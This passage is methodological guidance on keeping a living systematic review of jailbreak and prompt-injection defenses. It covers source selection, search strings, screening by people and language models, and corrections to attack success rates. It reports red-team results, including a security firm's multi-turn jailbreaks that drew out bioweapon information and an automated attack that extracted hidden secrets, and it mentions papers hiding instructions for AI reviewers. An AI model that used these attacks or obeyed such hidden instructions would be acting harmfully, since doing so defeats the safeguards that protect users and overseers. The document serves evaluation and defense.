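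The e-cigarette review hasn't reached that point, although part of its question has been answered. Cochrane found high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement therapy does, but the evidence on unwanted effects could still change. A review of jailbreak defenses will also have settled and unsettled parts, so its team should decide separately for each defense when to stop updating the evidence. *Interventions for myopia control in children* includes a yearly check of whether the question still matters, whether the evidence is still uncertain and whether more research is likely. The team could run the same check for each defense.

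A verdict that a defense fails can be final. Once someone has shown that a particular version fails on a particular model against an attacker with a modest budget, later failed attacks don't undo the result. If the developer repairs the defense, the repaired version needs its own entries and verdict.

Verdicts in favor of a defense are harder to settle. The antibiotics team could stop because future patients will probably respond much as earlier ones did. Last year's failed attacks are a weaker guide to next year's, which may use a new method or better tools. CEBM describes high certainty as strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, but an attack success rate has no fixed true value because it depends on what attackers do next. Years of serious, well-funded attacks that all failed would still be good evidence for a defense, and the review team could then reasonably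 search less often.

System designs are a partial exception. If an assistant has no means of sending email, hidden instructions can't make it send any, and this stays true as long as the software enforces the limit. Its other abilities may still be open to attack.

A lack of new studies is also a poor reason to retire a defense. Kim and colleagues will end living mode if two consecutive six-monthly searches find no new eligible trials. That is reasonable for a drug, because its effects don't change when researchers stop studying it. With a jailbreak defense, a year without new studies could mean that researchers tried to break it, failed and didn't publish, or that nobody tried.

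Most verdicts in a defense's favor will therefore become irrelevant before they are settled, when a company withdraws the model or operators replace the defense. The retirement notice should state the reason. Someone who still runs the defense needs to know whether the review ended because the defense was broken, few people still use it, or the reviewers ran out of money.

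## Searching for and screening new evidence

Every month after publishing its protocol, a living review team searches a fixed list of sources, checks who has cited the defenses it covers, groups papers that report the same experiment, and screens the rest. Test results can appear anywhere from a journal to a social media post, so the team needs to choose its sources as carefully as its search terms.

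### Sources, from slowest to fastest

Journal and conference papers come out last because peer review usually takes months. Referees catch missing details and unfair comparisons but rarely rerun an attack. The company may also have replaced the tested model before the paper appears. Reviewers should mark these entries "peer-reviewed" and date them by when the tests took place.

Most new attacks and defenses appear first on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Both teams that broke the circuit breakers defense posted their results there. Papers appear on arXiv quickly, but no referee has checked them and their authors can change them at any time. A review should label each one "preprint" and give the version number.

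A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. It usually comes out with the model and may be the only public evidence about the developer's private filters. However, the developer chooses which tests to report and may give a success rate without describing the attacker or the number of attempts. Reviewers should mark these results "developer's own test".

Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, sometimes have access to models before release and to expert attackers few academics could afford to hire. Their reports may leave out details that would help an attacker, and sometimes the model's name. Reports marked "government test" should include a note on the testers' access, since an ordinary user would have less.

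Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders who report flaws, and organizers of red-teaming competitions offer prizes for breaking defended models. Both give skilled people a reason to try hard, and competition organizers can also count failed attempts, which papers seldom do. But bounty results may stay confidential, and an announcement that nobody won the prize means little without the number of people who tried. An entry marked "bounty" or "competition" should give the prize, the number of participants and any attacks the rules prohibited.

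Security companies can publish quickly, and they often test products that many people use. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88%. A review limited to academic papers could miss this result. To write an entry, however, reviewers also need to know which model version the 88% belongs to, whether it counts attempts or requests, and who judged the answers. They should look for these details in Cisco's own report and ask the company for any that are missing. The mark "security company" should come with a note that Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are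 vulnerable.

Public posts are the fastest source of new evidence but the least reliable. Someone may share a screenshot of a jailbreak within hours of a model's release but leave out the model version, the settings or the number of failed tries. The output may also be fake or wrong. Reviewers should log such a post as an "unconfirmed lead" and add an entry to the review only when someone provides evidence that others can check.

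### Building and maintaining the search string

No single database covers all the evidence. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* (Kennett, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to search eight databases and three trial registries every three months, although its medical question is fairly narrow. The January 2026 review of jailbreak defenses relied mainly on Scopus. A living review could search arXiv, Scopus and a broad index such as OpenAlex. Reviewers could also manually check the pages where developers, government testers and security companies publish.

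A first search string might look like this:

```
("language model*" OR LLM* OR chatbot* OR "AI agent*")
AND
(jailbreak* OR "prompt injection*" OR "adversarial prompt*"
 OR guardrail* OR "safety filter*" OR "red team*")
```

The first group of terms excludes papers on unlocking phones and on road barriers. The search string doesn't require the word "defense", because the abstract of a paper on breaking a defense might not include it.

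Before relying on the search string, the team should collect 20 or 30 papers it knows are relevant and check that the search finds them all. The original circuit breakers paper is a useful test because its title mentions neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection. If the search misses a paper, the team should add a term from that paper's abstract and count how many irrelevant records the new term brings in.

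The vocabulary will keep changing, and screeners can help by reporting unfamiliar terms, as they do for Butler and colleagues. Relevant papers that the team finds by another route are especially helpful, because they show which words the search string lacks. When the team adds a term, it also has to search earlier years for it, or it will miss older papers that use it. The team should record each version of the string in a public log, with its date and the number of records from each database.

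Automated searches should cover records added to the database since the last search, as the e-cigarette team's searches do. A search by publication date would miss papers that the database indexes late.

AI search agents, which develop and run searches from a plain-language question, can help a team explore the topic. But guidance published by Cochrane advises against using them for any formal retrieval of evidence, partly because their results depend heavily on which data sources they can search.

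### Following citations and linking versions

A paper that attacks a named defense will almost always cite the paper that introduced it, so each month the team can use a citation index to list new papers that cite each defense it covers. For circuit breakers, this would probably have found both studies that the January 2026 review missed. Many papers cite a well-known defense only in passing, so reviewers should search the full text for the defense's name and read on only if it appears in the methods or results. Company reports and posts often cite nothing, and many commercial filters have no paper to cite, so in these cases the team has to search for the product's name.

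The same experiment often appears several times. Suppose the team that broke the hypothetical Filter F posts a preprint in April with 70 successes on 100 requests. In July, the team adds a second model to the preprint. The conference version comes out in December under a new title and reports 66 successes on the first model, because the team used a stricter judge. Reviewers who count these as three studies will believe that three teams broke the filter.

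Butler and colleagues give all papers from one study the same ID and classify each later paper as "new data" or "citation only". Under that system, the July version adds an entry for the second model. The December version changes the first entry from 70 to 66, and the record keeps the old figure with the reason for the change. The record should also keep the date of the first preprint, because it shows when the break became public.

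Software can match identical titles and identifiers, but it will miss some duplicates. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 530 cases in six sets of review records where two records shared a title or other identifying detail. One article had received two ID numbers because it had appeared twice. When the title has also changed, a person has to compare the authors, models, request sets and results.

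### Screening by people

The two people who screen titles and abstracts should keep any paper that might qualify. They then read the full text of those papers and decide again, and a third person settles disagreements. The screeners should judge criteria that an abstract rarely covers, such as whether the attacker adapted to the defense, only when they read the full text.

Two measures describe how well a screener does. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that the screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that the screener rejects. Suppose a month's search returns 600 records, of which 20 are relevant, and a screener has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

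- The screener finds 19 of the relevant papers (20 × 0.95) and misses 1.
- Of the 580 irrelevant papers, 58 get through as false alarms (580 × 0.10).
- Someone then has to look at 77 papers, of which about a quarter are relevant.

At 2 minutes per abstract, two people would need a combined 40 hours to screen all 600 records but only about 5 hours for the 77. Software with this accuracy would save most of that time but would miss one paper a month, which could be the only one to report an attack that breaks a defense.

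People also miss papers. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If two people made such mistakes independently, both would miss only 1.7% of relevant papers (0.13²). The real figure is probably higher because the same abstract can mislead both people.

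### Screening by classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from a team's past decisions which words make a paper likely to qualify. Aigner and colleagues compared four such classifiers with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the records of six medical reviews. On average, the language model matched a single person's sensitivity and one classifier exceeded it, but both let through more irrelevant papers than the person did. The other three classifiers had lower sensitivity but let through fewer irrelevant papers.

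Aigner and colleagues consider classifiers suitable for extending existing, non-critical reviews, because these reviews already have screening decisions to train on. A living review adds more of these decisions every month. However, the researchers split each review's records at random, so they didn't specifically test the classifiers on papers newer than the training papers. A classifier trained on last year's jailbreak papers might well reject a paper on a new kind of attack because its vocabulary is unfamiliar.

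A language model doesn't need past screening decisions, because the team can give it the review's criteria. The best recent results come from otto-SR, a system that screens papers and extracts their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, in which otto-SR had far higher sensitivity than graduate-level researchers and almost the same specificity. When used to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. But UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that the developers had not released the system to the public as of 2026.

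Other results are much less encouraging. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on open models and found that the average prompt let through most of the irrelevant papers. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Two models found at least 90% of the relevant papers in every review, while the third found as few as 77%.

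The worst results come from software engineering, probably the field in this group closest to jailbreak research. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,726 papers from 24 reviews. The models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for seven older models.

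The table applies the published rates to the same month of 600 records. The specificity for Huotala and colleagues was calculated from their other averages.

| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 580 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR (*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*) | 96.7% | 97.9% | 19 | 12 |
| Researchers in the same test | 81.7% | 98.1% | 16 | 11 |
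| One person, as cited by Aigner and colleagues | 86% | 79% | 17 | 122 |
| Average of 515 prompts (*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*) | 83.6% | 36.6% | 17 | 368 |
| Average of eight models (Huotala and colleagues) | 41% | about 94% | 8 | 35 |

Several differences could explain the gap. The medical reviews may have had clearer criteria. In addition, otto-SR is a purpose-built system, while Huotala and colleagues gave every model the same general prompt. They also set most of the new models to low reasoning effort, because more effort had made little difference in their earlier tests. In a larger test of nine models, the review mattered more than the model, and the share of relevant papers missed ranged from 18% to 85% depending on the review. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that any published rate will hold for its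 own question.

Adding a second language model helps less than adding a second person might. Huotala and colleagues found that models mostly agreed with each other, and they point out that models that agree may be making the same mistakes. On seven difficult reviews, they cut the average share of missed papers from 88% to 83% by splitting compound criteria and removing those that couldn't be judged from an abstract.

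### Checking a model before trusting it

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Cochrane and three similar organizations support its aims in a joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues. The statement holds reviewers responsible for the whole review and requires them to show that AI doesn't compromise its rigor and to report the tool, its version and the dates of use. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that any use of AI for screening, data extraction or quality assessment must be validated within the review. This is sensible because Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies in this area rarely reported verifiable safeguards.

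A living review is a good place for such a test. Flemyng and Lenkewitz warn against trusting a model that has already seen the test material, comparing it to a student who has seen a leaked exam paper. Each month's new papers largely avoid this problem because they came out after the model was trained.

In the example above, two people screening by hand for three months would find about 60 relevant papers to compare with the model's choices. If the model also finds all 60, its true sensitivity is probably above 95%, because a model with 95% sensitivity would find all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

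*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) describes a Cochrane study that is trying out two commercial tools. The study drops a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that found 54 of 60 relevant papers (90%) could stay, because its interval reaches about 96%. These limits remove tools that are unlikely to reach 95% sensitivity, so a review team that wants proof of 95% needs a stricter rule.

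Until a model passes, it can serve as an extra screener that adds papers to the reading list but can't remove any. Flemyng and colleagues suggest a similar role for AI in rapid reviews, where only one person often screens the abstracts. If that person misses 13% of relevant papers and the model independently misses 5%, together they miss less than 1%.

Data extraction needs its own check. In the otto-SR test, the system extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. But a record entry for a jailbreak defense has 12 fields, so if errors were independent, only about 42% of the system's entries would be correct in every field (0.931¹²), and about 7% of those made by one researcher. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for evaluating screening models, presents it as a hypothesis that its advice also applies to data extraction, because nobody has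 yet tested this in software engineering. A model could reasonably draft each entry and quote the passage behind every field, so that two people can check the entry against the paper.

Papers about jailbreaks may also contain text that manipulates the model screening them. The text may be an example in an appendix, or an author may have hidden instructions to make AI reviewers favor the paper. NIST's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component applies here. The screening model should have no tools, internet access or permission to edit the record, and should handle one paper at a time so that one paper can't affect decisions about others. It should answer only "include", "exclude" or "unsure", with a short quotation as its reason. If it refuses to read a paper or gives any other answer, a person should screen the paper. People should also check a random sample of the model's exclusions,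 since a manipulated answer can look normal.

### Estimating how many studies are missing

The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough idea of how many studies both have missed. Suppose that over several months the keyword search finds 40 relevant studies and the citation search finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The keyword search therefore found 24 of the citation search's 30 studies, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all relevant studies, the total is 50:

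$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Together the searches found 46 different studies (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 are missing. With so few studies, the number missing could easily be anywhere from none to nine.

The calculation also assumes that a study found in one search is no more or less likely to be found in the other. In practice, both searches tend to find well-known academic papers and miss obscure reports, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the searches covered different kinds of source, such as journals and company websites, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. The team should publish the estimate with this warning and use it mainly to detect when a search is getting worse.

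### What no search finds

The overlap method can't count results that never become public. Researchers who fail to break a defense have little reason to write a paper about it, and journals have little reason to publish one, so the defense looks weaker than it is. Some successful attacks also stay private, because criminals keep working methods secret and researchers may withhold an attack until the developer has fixed the flaw. Leaving out these attacks makes the defense look stronger than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a given defense, so reviewers can't assume that they cancel out.

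Medical reviewers can use trial registries to find trials that ended without publishing results. Without such a registry, a team reviewing jailbreak defenses can ask researchers who have published attacks which other defenses they tried and failed to break, and ask companies how many people took part in a bounty and for how long. It can also invite researchers to submit failed attacks in the format of a record entry, including the budget and the attacker's access. Reviewers need the budget because a failure after ten minutes is nearly worthless as evidence, unlike one after 200 hours of expert work.

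Private attacks that succeed are harder to find, because the people who have them usually benefit from keeping them secret. The team should therefore never record a defense as "unbroken". It can state that it had found no public break as of the search date, and describe the serious attempts it knows about.

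## Making attack success rates comparable

Comparing attack success rates from two studies of the same defense is usually a mistake, because the rates measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken it to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Medical reviewers would reject such a trial, but the researchers found similar comparisons in well-known jailbreak papers.

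They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. First, the rates have to estimate comparable quantities, with the same kind of attacker, similar requests and the same way of counting. Second, each study has to measure its quantity accurately, which depends largely on the judge. When a comparison fails either condition, reviewers can sometimes fix it, but they often need data that the papers don't include.

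### Counting attempts and requests

A success rate per request means little without the number of attempts allowed, so reviewers should record it as a rate "within *k* attempts". If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, a simple formula gives this rate:

$$\text{rate within } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With a 1% chance per attempt, the rate within 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

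Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new attack drew 392 answers to each request and needed only one success, while the older attack got a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a success rate of 98%, so the reported gap doesn't show which attack is better.

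The number of answers allowed per request can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on one small model. An attack that kept rewording the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, and an attack that used a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. With up to five answers per request for both attacks, the rewording attack succeeded on 16% and the fictional-scenario attack on 66%. The rewording attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

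The best remedy is to log which attempt succeeded on each request. In the Filter F example, suppose that 22 of the 70 successes in March came within 5 attempts and that the September team allowed only 5. The comparable rates are then 22% and 30%, so the apparent improvement from 70% to 30% disappears. With 100 requests each, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is still imperfect, because an attacker with 20 attempts may use the first few to explore and so succeed less often in the first 5 than an attacker limited to 5.

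An attack's settings also affect its success rate, even when the budget is fixed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how the success rate varies across versions of the same attack. The highest of these rates matters most when judging a defense, but reviewers should also record how many versions the team tried, because each version is another chance to succeed.

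### When attempts aren't independent

If reviewers without a log use the formula to convert a rate per attempt into a rate within *k* attempts, they are assuming that every request is equally hard. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but the rate within 100 attempts is only 43% (0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)). When some requests are harder than others, the actual rate is always lower than the formula predicts, as long as the attempts don't build on each other.

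Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. The average rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 attempts rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Two tests can therefore have the same rate per attempt but very different rates within *k* attempts.

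An attacker who learns from refusals may be more likely to succeed on the twentieth attempt than on the first, which can push the success rate above the formula's result. Extra attempts are less useful when the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because repeating a prompt then achieves nothing. They are also less useful when a company may suspend an account after several suspicious requests.

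Better statistical models can account for variation in the chances of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a method called SABER, which estimates this variation and can use 100 samples to predict the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts. It was designed for repeated sampling, so reviewers shouldn't use it to predict how often a person who changes approach will succeed.

### Tests of 25 and 500 rounds

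Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a short test can be in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker made 10 attempts per round and learned from the answers. Because the study measures leaks of hidden instructions, its rates don't apply to jailbreaks that seek dangerous information.

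After 25 rounds, most of the defenses still looked strong, although several had leaked something. In longer runs, five defenses failed almost completely, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. An output filter had no detected leaks in 500 rounds, either alone or combined with all the other defenses. The other defenses combined without the filter had small leaks in 23 of 5,000 attempts but never failed badly.

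The failures came suddenly, after long periods with little or no leakage. Deep and colleagues warn against relying on tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds is too few, because two defenses lasted more than 240 rounds before failing.

The scoring also favored the two survivors. The output filter blocks answers that contain text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring program looks for the same kind of text, so both could miss a paraphrased or encoded secret, as the researchers acknowledge. A reviewer should therefore record only that the attacker extracted no secrets word for word, not that nothing leaked.

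### What zero successes can show

A result of 0 successes in 100 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. To find out how high it could be, a reviewer can look for the rate at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3\%$$

If every attack attempt fails, the upper limit on the attack success rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a team needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

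A defense that withstands 250 attempts could therefore have a true failure rate of up to 1.2% per attempt. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 2,770 attempts is about 94%. The defense that failed in round 277 of the study by Deep and colleagues could have failed even if the attacker had learned nothing.

For the two surviving setups, the researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attempts, which would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02% if the attempts were independent. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would make 30,000, so a reviewer should ask which number is right.) But the attempts within a run build on each other. Each setup had only three independent runs, and zero failures in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63% per run. The record should give both the number of attempts and the number of runs.

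Neither limit applies to a different kind of attacker. For example, ten thousand failed attempts with one automated method don't put an upper limit on how often a skilled person would succeed.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Like a screener, a judge can miss real successes, which lowers its sensitivity, or count failures as successes, which lowers its specificity. If both measures are known, a formula from medical testing corrects the observed rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges:

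$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 counts 12% of outputs as successes. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.82, or about 4.9%. Working forward from 1,000 outputs confirms this:

- Of 49 real successes, the judge recognizes about 44.
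- Of 951 failures, it wrongly counts about 76 as successes.
- The total is 120, or 12% of the outputs.

Most of the "successes" the judge reports in this example are false positives, although its sensitivity and specificity both look good. This is typical when few attacks really succeed, as happens when a defense works well.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because people have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity by labeling a sample of outputs. If they labeled 100 real successes and 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula would run from 0% to about 11%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labeling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 2–8%.

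Small errors in the specificity change the corrected rate a lot. A specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.92 would make the corrected rate zero, and 0.95 would make it about 8%. A specificity below 0.88 would give a negative rate, which is a sign that the judge's error rates don't apply to the study.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge with a specificity of 0.92 checks 20 failed attempts on the same request and its errors are independent, it will count at least one as a success 81% of the time (1 − 0.92²⁰). A defense that never failed would then appear to fail on 81% of requests. Reviewers therefore can't apply error rates measured on single outputs directly to the success rate within 20 attempts. They have to correct the rate per attempt, or have people check at least one flagged output for every request counted as a success.

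### Why one correction doesn't fit every study

The correction is not easy to apply because a judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

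Different judges can give very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% according to a language model that also considered how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers had not validated the second judge for this task, so 2.7% may not be right. But 31 of the 50 final answers they examined from one of the three models merely translated the request back into English, so the first judge was clearly counting failures as successes.

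*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) checked judges against 6,642 outputs labeled by people. An automated judge had already flagged them all as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). The paper then tested four other judges on a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time. One judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Accuracy also varied between attacks, and averaging several judges didn't solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

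The study shows that judges are unreliable on the outputs that decide a success rate, and that some attacks can benefit more than others from their mistakes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The sample left out everything the first judge had considered safe, including the many plain refusals that are easy to recognize. The results therefore don't mean that judges are no better than chance on all outputs, and reviewers can't use them to estimate overall sensitivity or specificity.

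Applying the same correction to several models can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a shared correction gave the wrong model the higher accuracy, with high confidence. The test used exam questions rather than jailbreaks, but the same mathematics applies. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect as that number gets smaller. The number is 0.82 in the example above and close to zero for a judge that is nearly guessing.

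A review team should correct an attack success rate only if people have labeled a sample of outputs from the same combination of defense, model and attack. If a paper doesn't include such a sample, the team can ask the authors for their saved outputs and label some itself. If the authors can't share them, the team should report the observed rate uncorrected and name the judge beside it.

### Successful attacks with useless answers

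A model may agree to help and then give a useless answer, and even a perfect judge has to decide whether that counts as a successful attack. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, addressed this by giving refusals a score of zero and rating other answers on how specific and convincing they are. A wrong answer can still score well if it is specific and convincing.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured correctness directly in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy on math fell by as much as 92%. This suggested that many successful jailbreaks might be less dangerous than their success rates implied.

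Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on models from their own company, Anthropic, using multiple-choice science questions. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when given the most time to think. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%. Losses were generally larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and an early experiment on a longer task found an average loss of 40%, so multiple-choice tests may understate the effect on complex work.

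Reviewers should record the quality of the jailbroken answers separately from the success rate, along with how the researchers measured it. They shouldn't reduce the success rate by a standard amount to allow for useless answers, because a reduction based on an older model would probably be too large for a newer one, which would make the defense look better than it is.

### Different baselines and refused requests

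Success rates without a defense also vary between papers. In the catalogue by Barcha Correia and colleagues, one training method cuts the success rate of an automated attack on Llama 2 7B from 17.7% to 2.5%. Another defense cuts the rate from 2.1% to 0%, apparently against the same attack on the same or a closely related model. The first defense's final rate is higher than the second's starting rate, so comparing the final rates reveals little about which defense is better. Comparing percentage reductions doesn't solve the problem either, because the second defense had far fewer successful attacks to stop.

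The undefended baseline needs the same number of attempts per request as the test of the defense. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the strictest judge counted a success on 50% of requests, and an informal check by a person found about 42%. Comparing a defended model's success rate within 100 attempts with an undefended model's rate from a single attempt can make a useful defense look harmful.

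Average success rates can also differ because of what they include. In the same study, the average under the refusal-phrase judge was 68.3% across eight attacks, but 62.1% when the researchers also counted plain requests. Reviewers should therefore record the rates for individual attacks wherever the paper gives them.

Some of the requests may be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published collection. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the company's policy, that answering two would not, and that the other seven were borderline. No statistical correction can make a success rate on such requests measure safety, but a team with results for each request can remove the unsuitable ones and recalculate.

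An attack success rate measured on a model alone also shouldn't be treated as the rate for a complete product. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. Earlier studies that attacked models without filters may therefore have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

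But running every filter at once also blocks more harmless requests. If each of five filters blocks 3% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). Readers therefore need to see the share of harmless requests refused beside every attack success rate, but the catalogue's tables give it for only two defenses.

The refusal rate on harmless requests also needs a baseline and a confidence interval. Filter F blocks 3% of harmless requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1–6%, while the model alone refuses 0.5%. If another filter has a lower attack success rate but blocks 15% of harmless requests, the record should include both figures and let readers choose, since a children's tutoring service and a research laboratory may reasonably choose differently.

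### Rules for comparing results

A review team can convert a result when it has the necessary data:

- With a log of attempts, recalculate both rates for the smaller of the two budgets.
- With labeled outputs from the same defense, model and attack, correct the rate for the judge's errors and give the confidence interval.
- With zero successes, calculate the upper limit, and state the numbers of attempts and independent runs.

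Other results should appear as the study reported them. If a paper gives only a success rate within 20 attempts, the team shouldn't use the formula to estimate the rate within 5 or 100. The team should report the rates with and without the defense together, and put answer quality and refusals of harmless requests in separate columns. Combining these into one score would hide why scores differ.

The team should leave a rate out of comparisons if the study doesn't explain how it counted successes or how many attempts it allowed. The same applies if the judge only looked for refusal phrases, or if many of the requests weren't harmful and the results for each request are unavailable. The team should compare rates for a model alone separately from rates for a complete product.

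A study left out of a comparison should stay in the record, because even one confirmed successful attack shows that a defense can fail under the test's conditions, even if the failure rate is unknown.

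## Judging the risk of bias in defense and attack studies

Two attack success rates can be comparable and still both be far too low if neither team tried seriously to break the defense it was testing, and no conversion can correct this. Reviewers therefore also have to appraise how each team designed and reported its study, which Barcha Correia and colleagues don't describe doing for their catalogue. Medical reviewers have published tools for such appraisals. None of them fits a jailbreak study as it stands, but together they supply many of the parts for one that does.

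### How the clinical tools work

Cochrane recommends the RoB 2 tool for randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's five domains, or places where bias can enter: the randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome, and the choice of which results to report.

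In each domain, raters answer signalling questions, which are mostly about facts, such as whether the people who assessed the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. They can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgment of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which raters can override if they write down why. The overall judgment is normally that of the worst domain, because even perfect randomization doesn't make up for a badly measured outcome. A trial with some concerns in several domains can also be judged to be at high risk overall.

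Raters apply RoB 2 to one result at a time because a trial might record deaths reliably but pain unreliably. A single grade for the whole trial would mislead readers about one of those results.

Three other tools work in a similar way for other kinds of study, and all three have recent new versions:

| Tool | What it appraises | Domains | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 | Randomized trials | Randomization; departures from planned treatment; missing data; outcome measurement; selective reporting | 2019 |
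| ROBINS-I | Comparisons of treatments without randomization | Confounding; classification of treatments; selection of participants; departures from planned treatment; missing data; outcome measurement; selective reporting | Version 2, launched in November 2024 |
| QUADAS | Accuracy of diagnostic tests | Participants; the test; the condition it should detect; analysis | QUADAS-3, February 2026 |
| PROBAST | Models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease | Participants and data sources; predictors; outcome; analysis | PROBAST+AI, March 2025 |

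ROBINS-I starts with confounding, which occurs when something other than the treatment differs between the groups and affects the outcome. The new version adds algorithms like those in RoB 2 and a short triage section that lets raters assign the worst rating, "critical", without finishing the form, according to its developers' announcement, *ROBINS-I V2* (2024). The developers expected to refine it, and the form by Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, is dated 20 November 2025.

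QUADAS-2 graded whole studies. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) grades each estimate instead, and adds a useful step in which reviewers describe the ideal study for their question before looking at any real one. They do this once per review, according to the University of Bristol, and then judge each estimate against that description.

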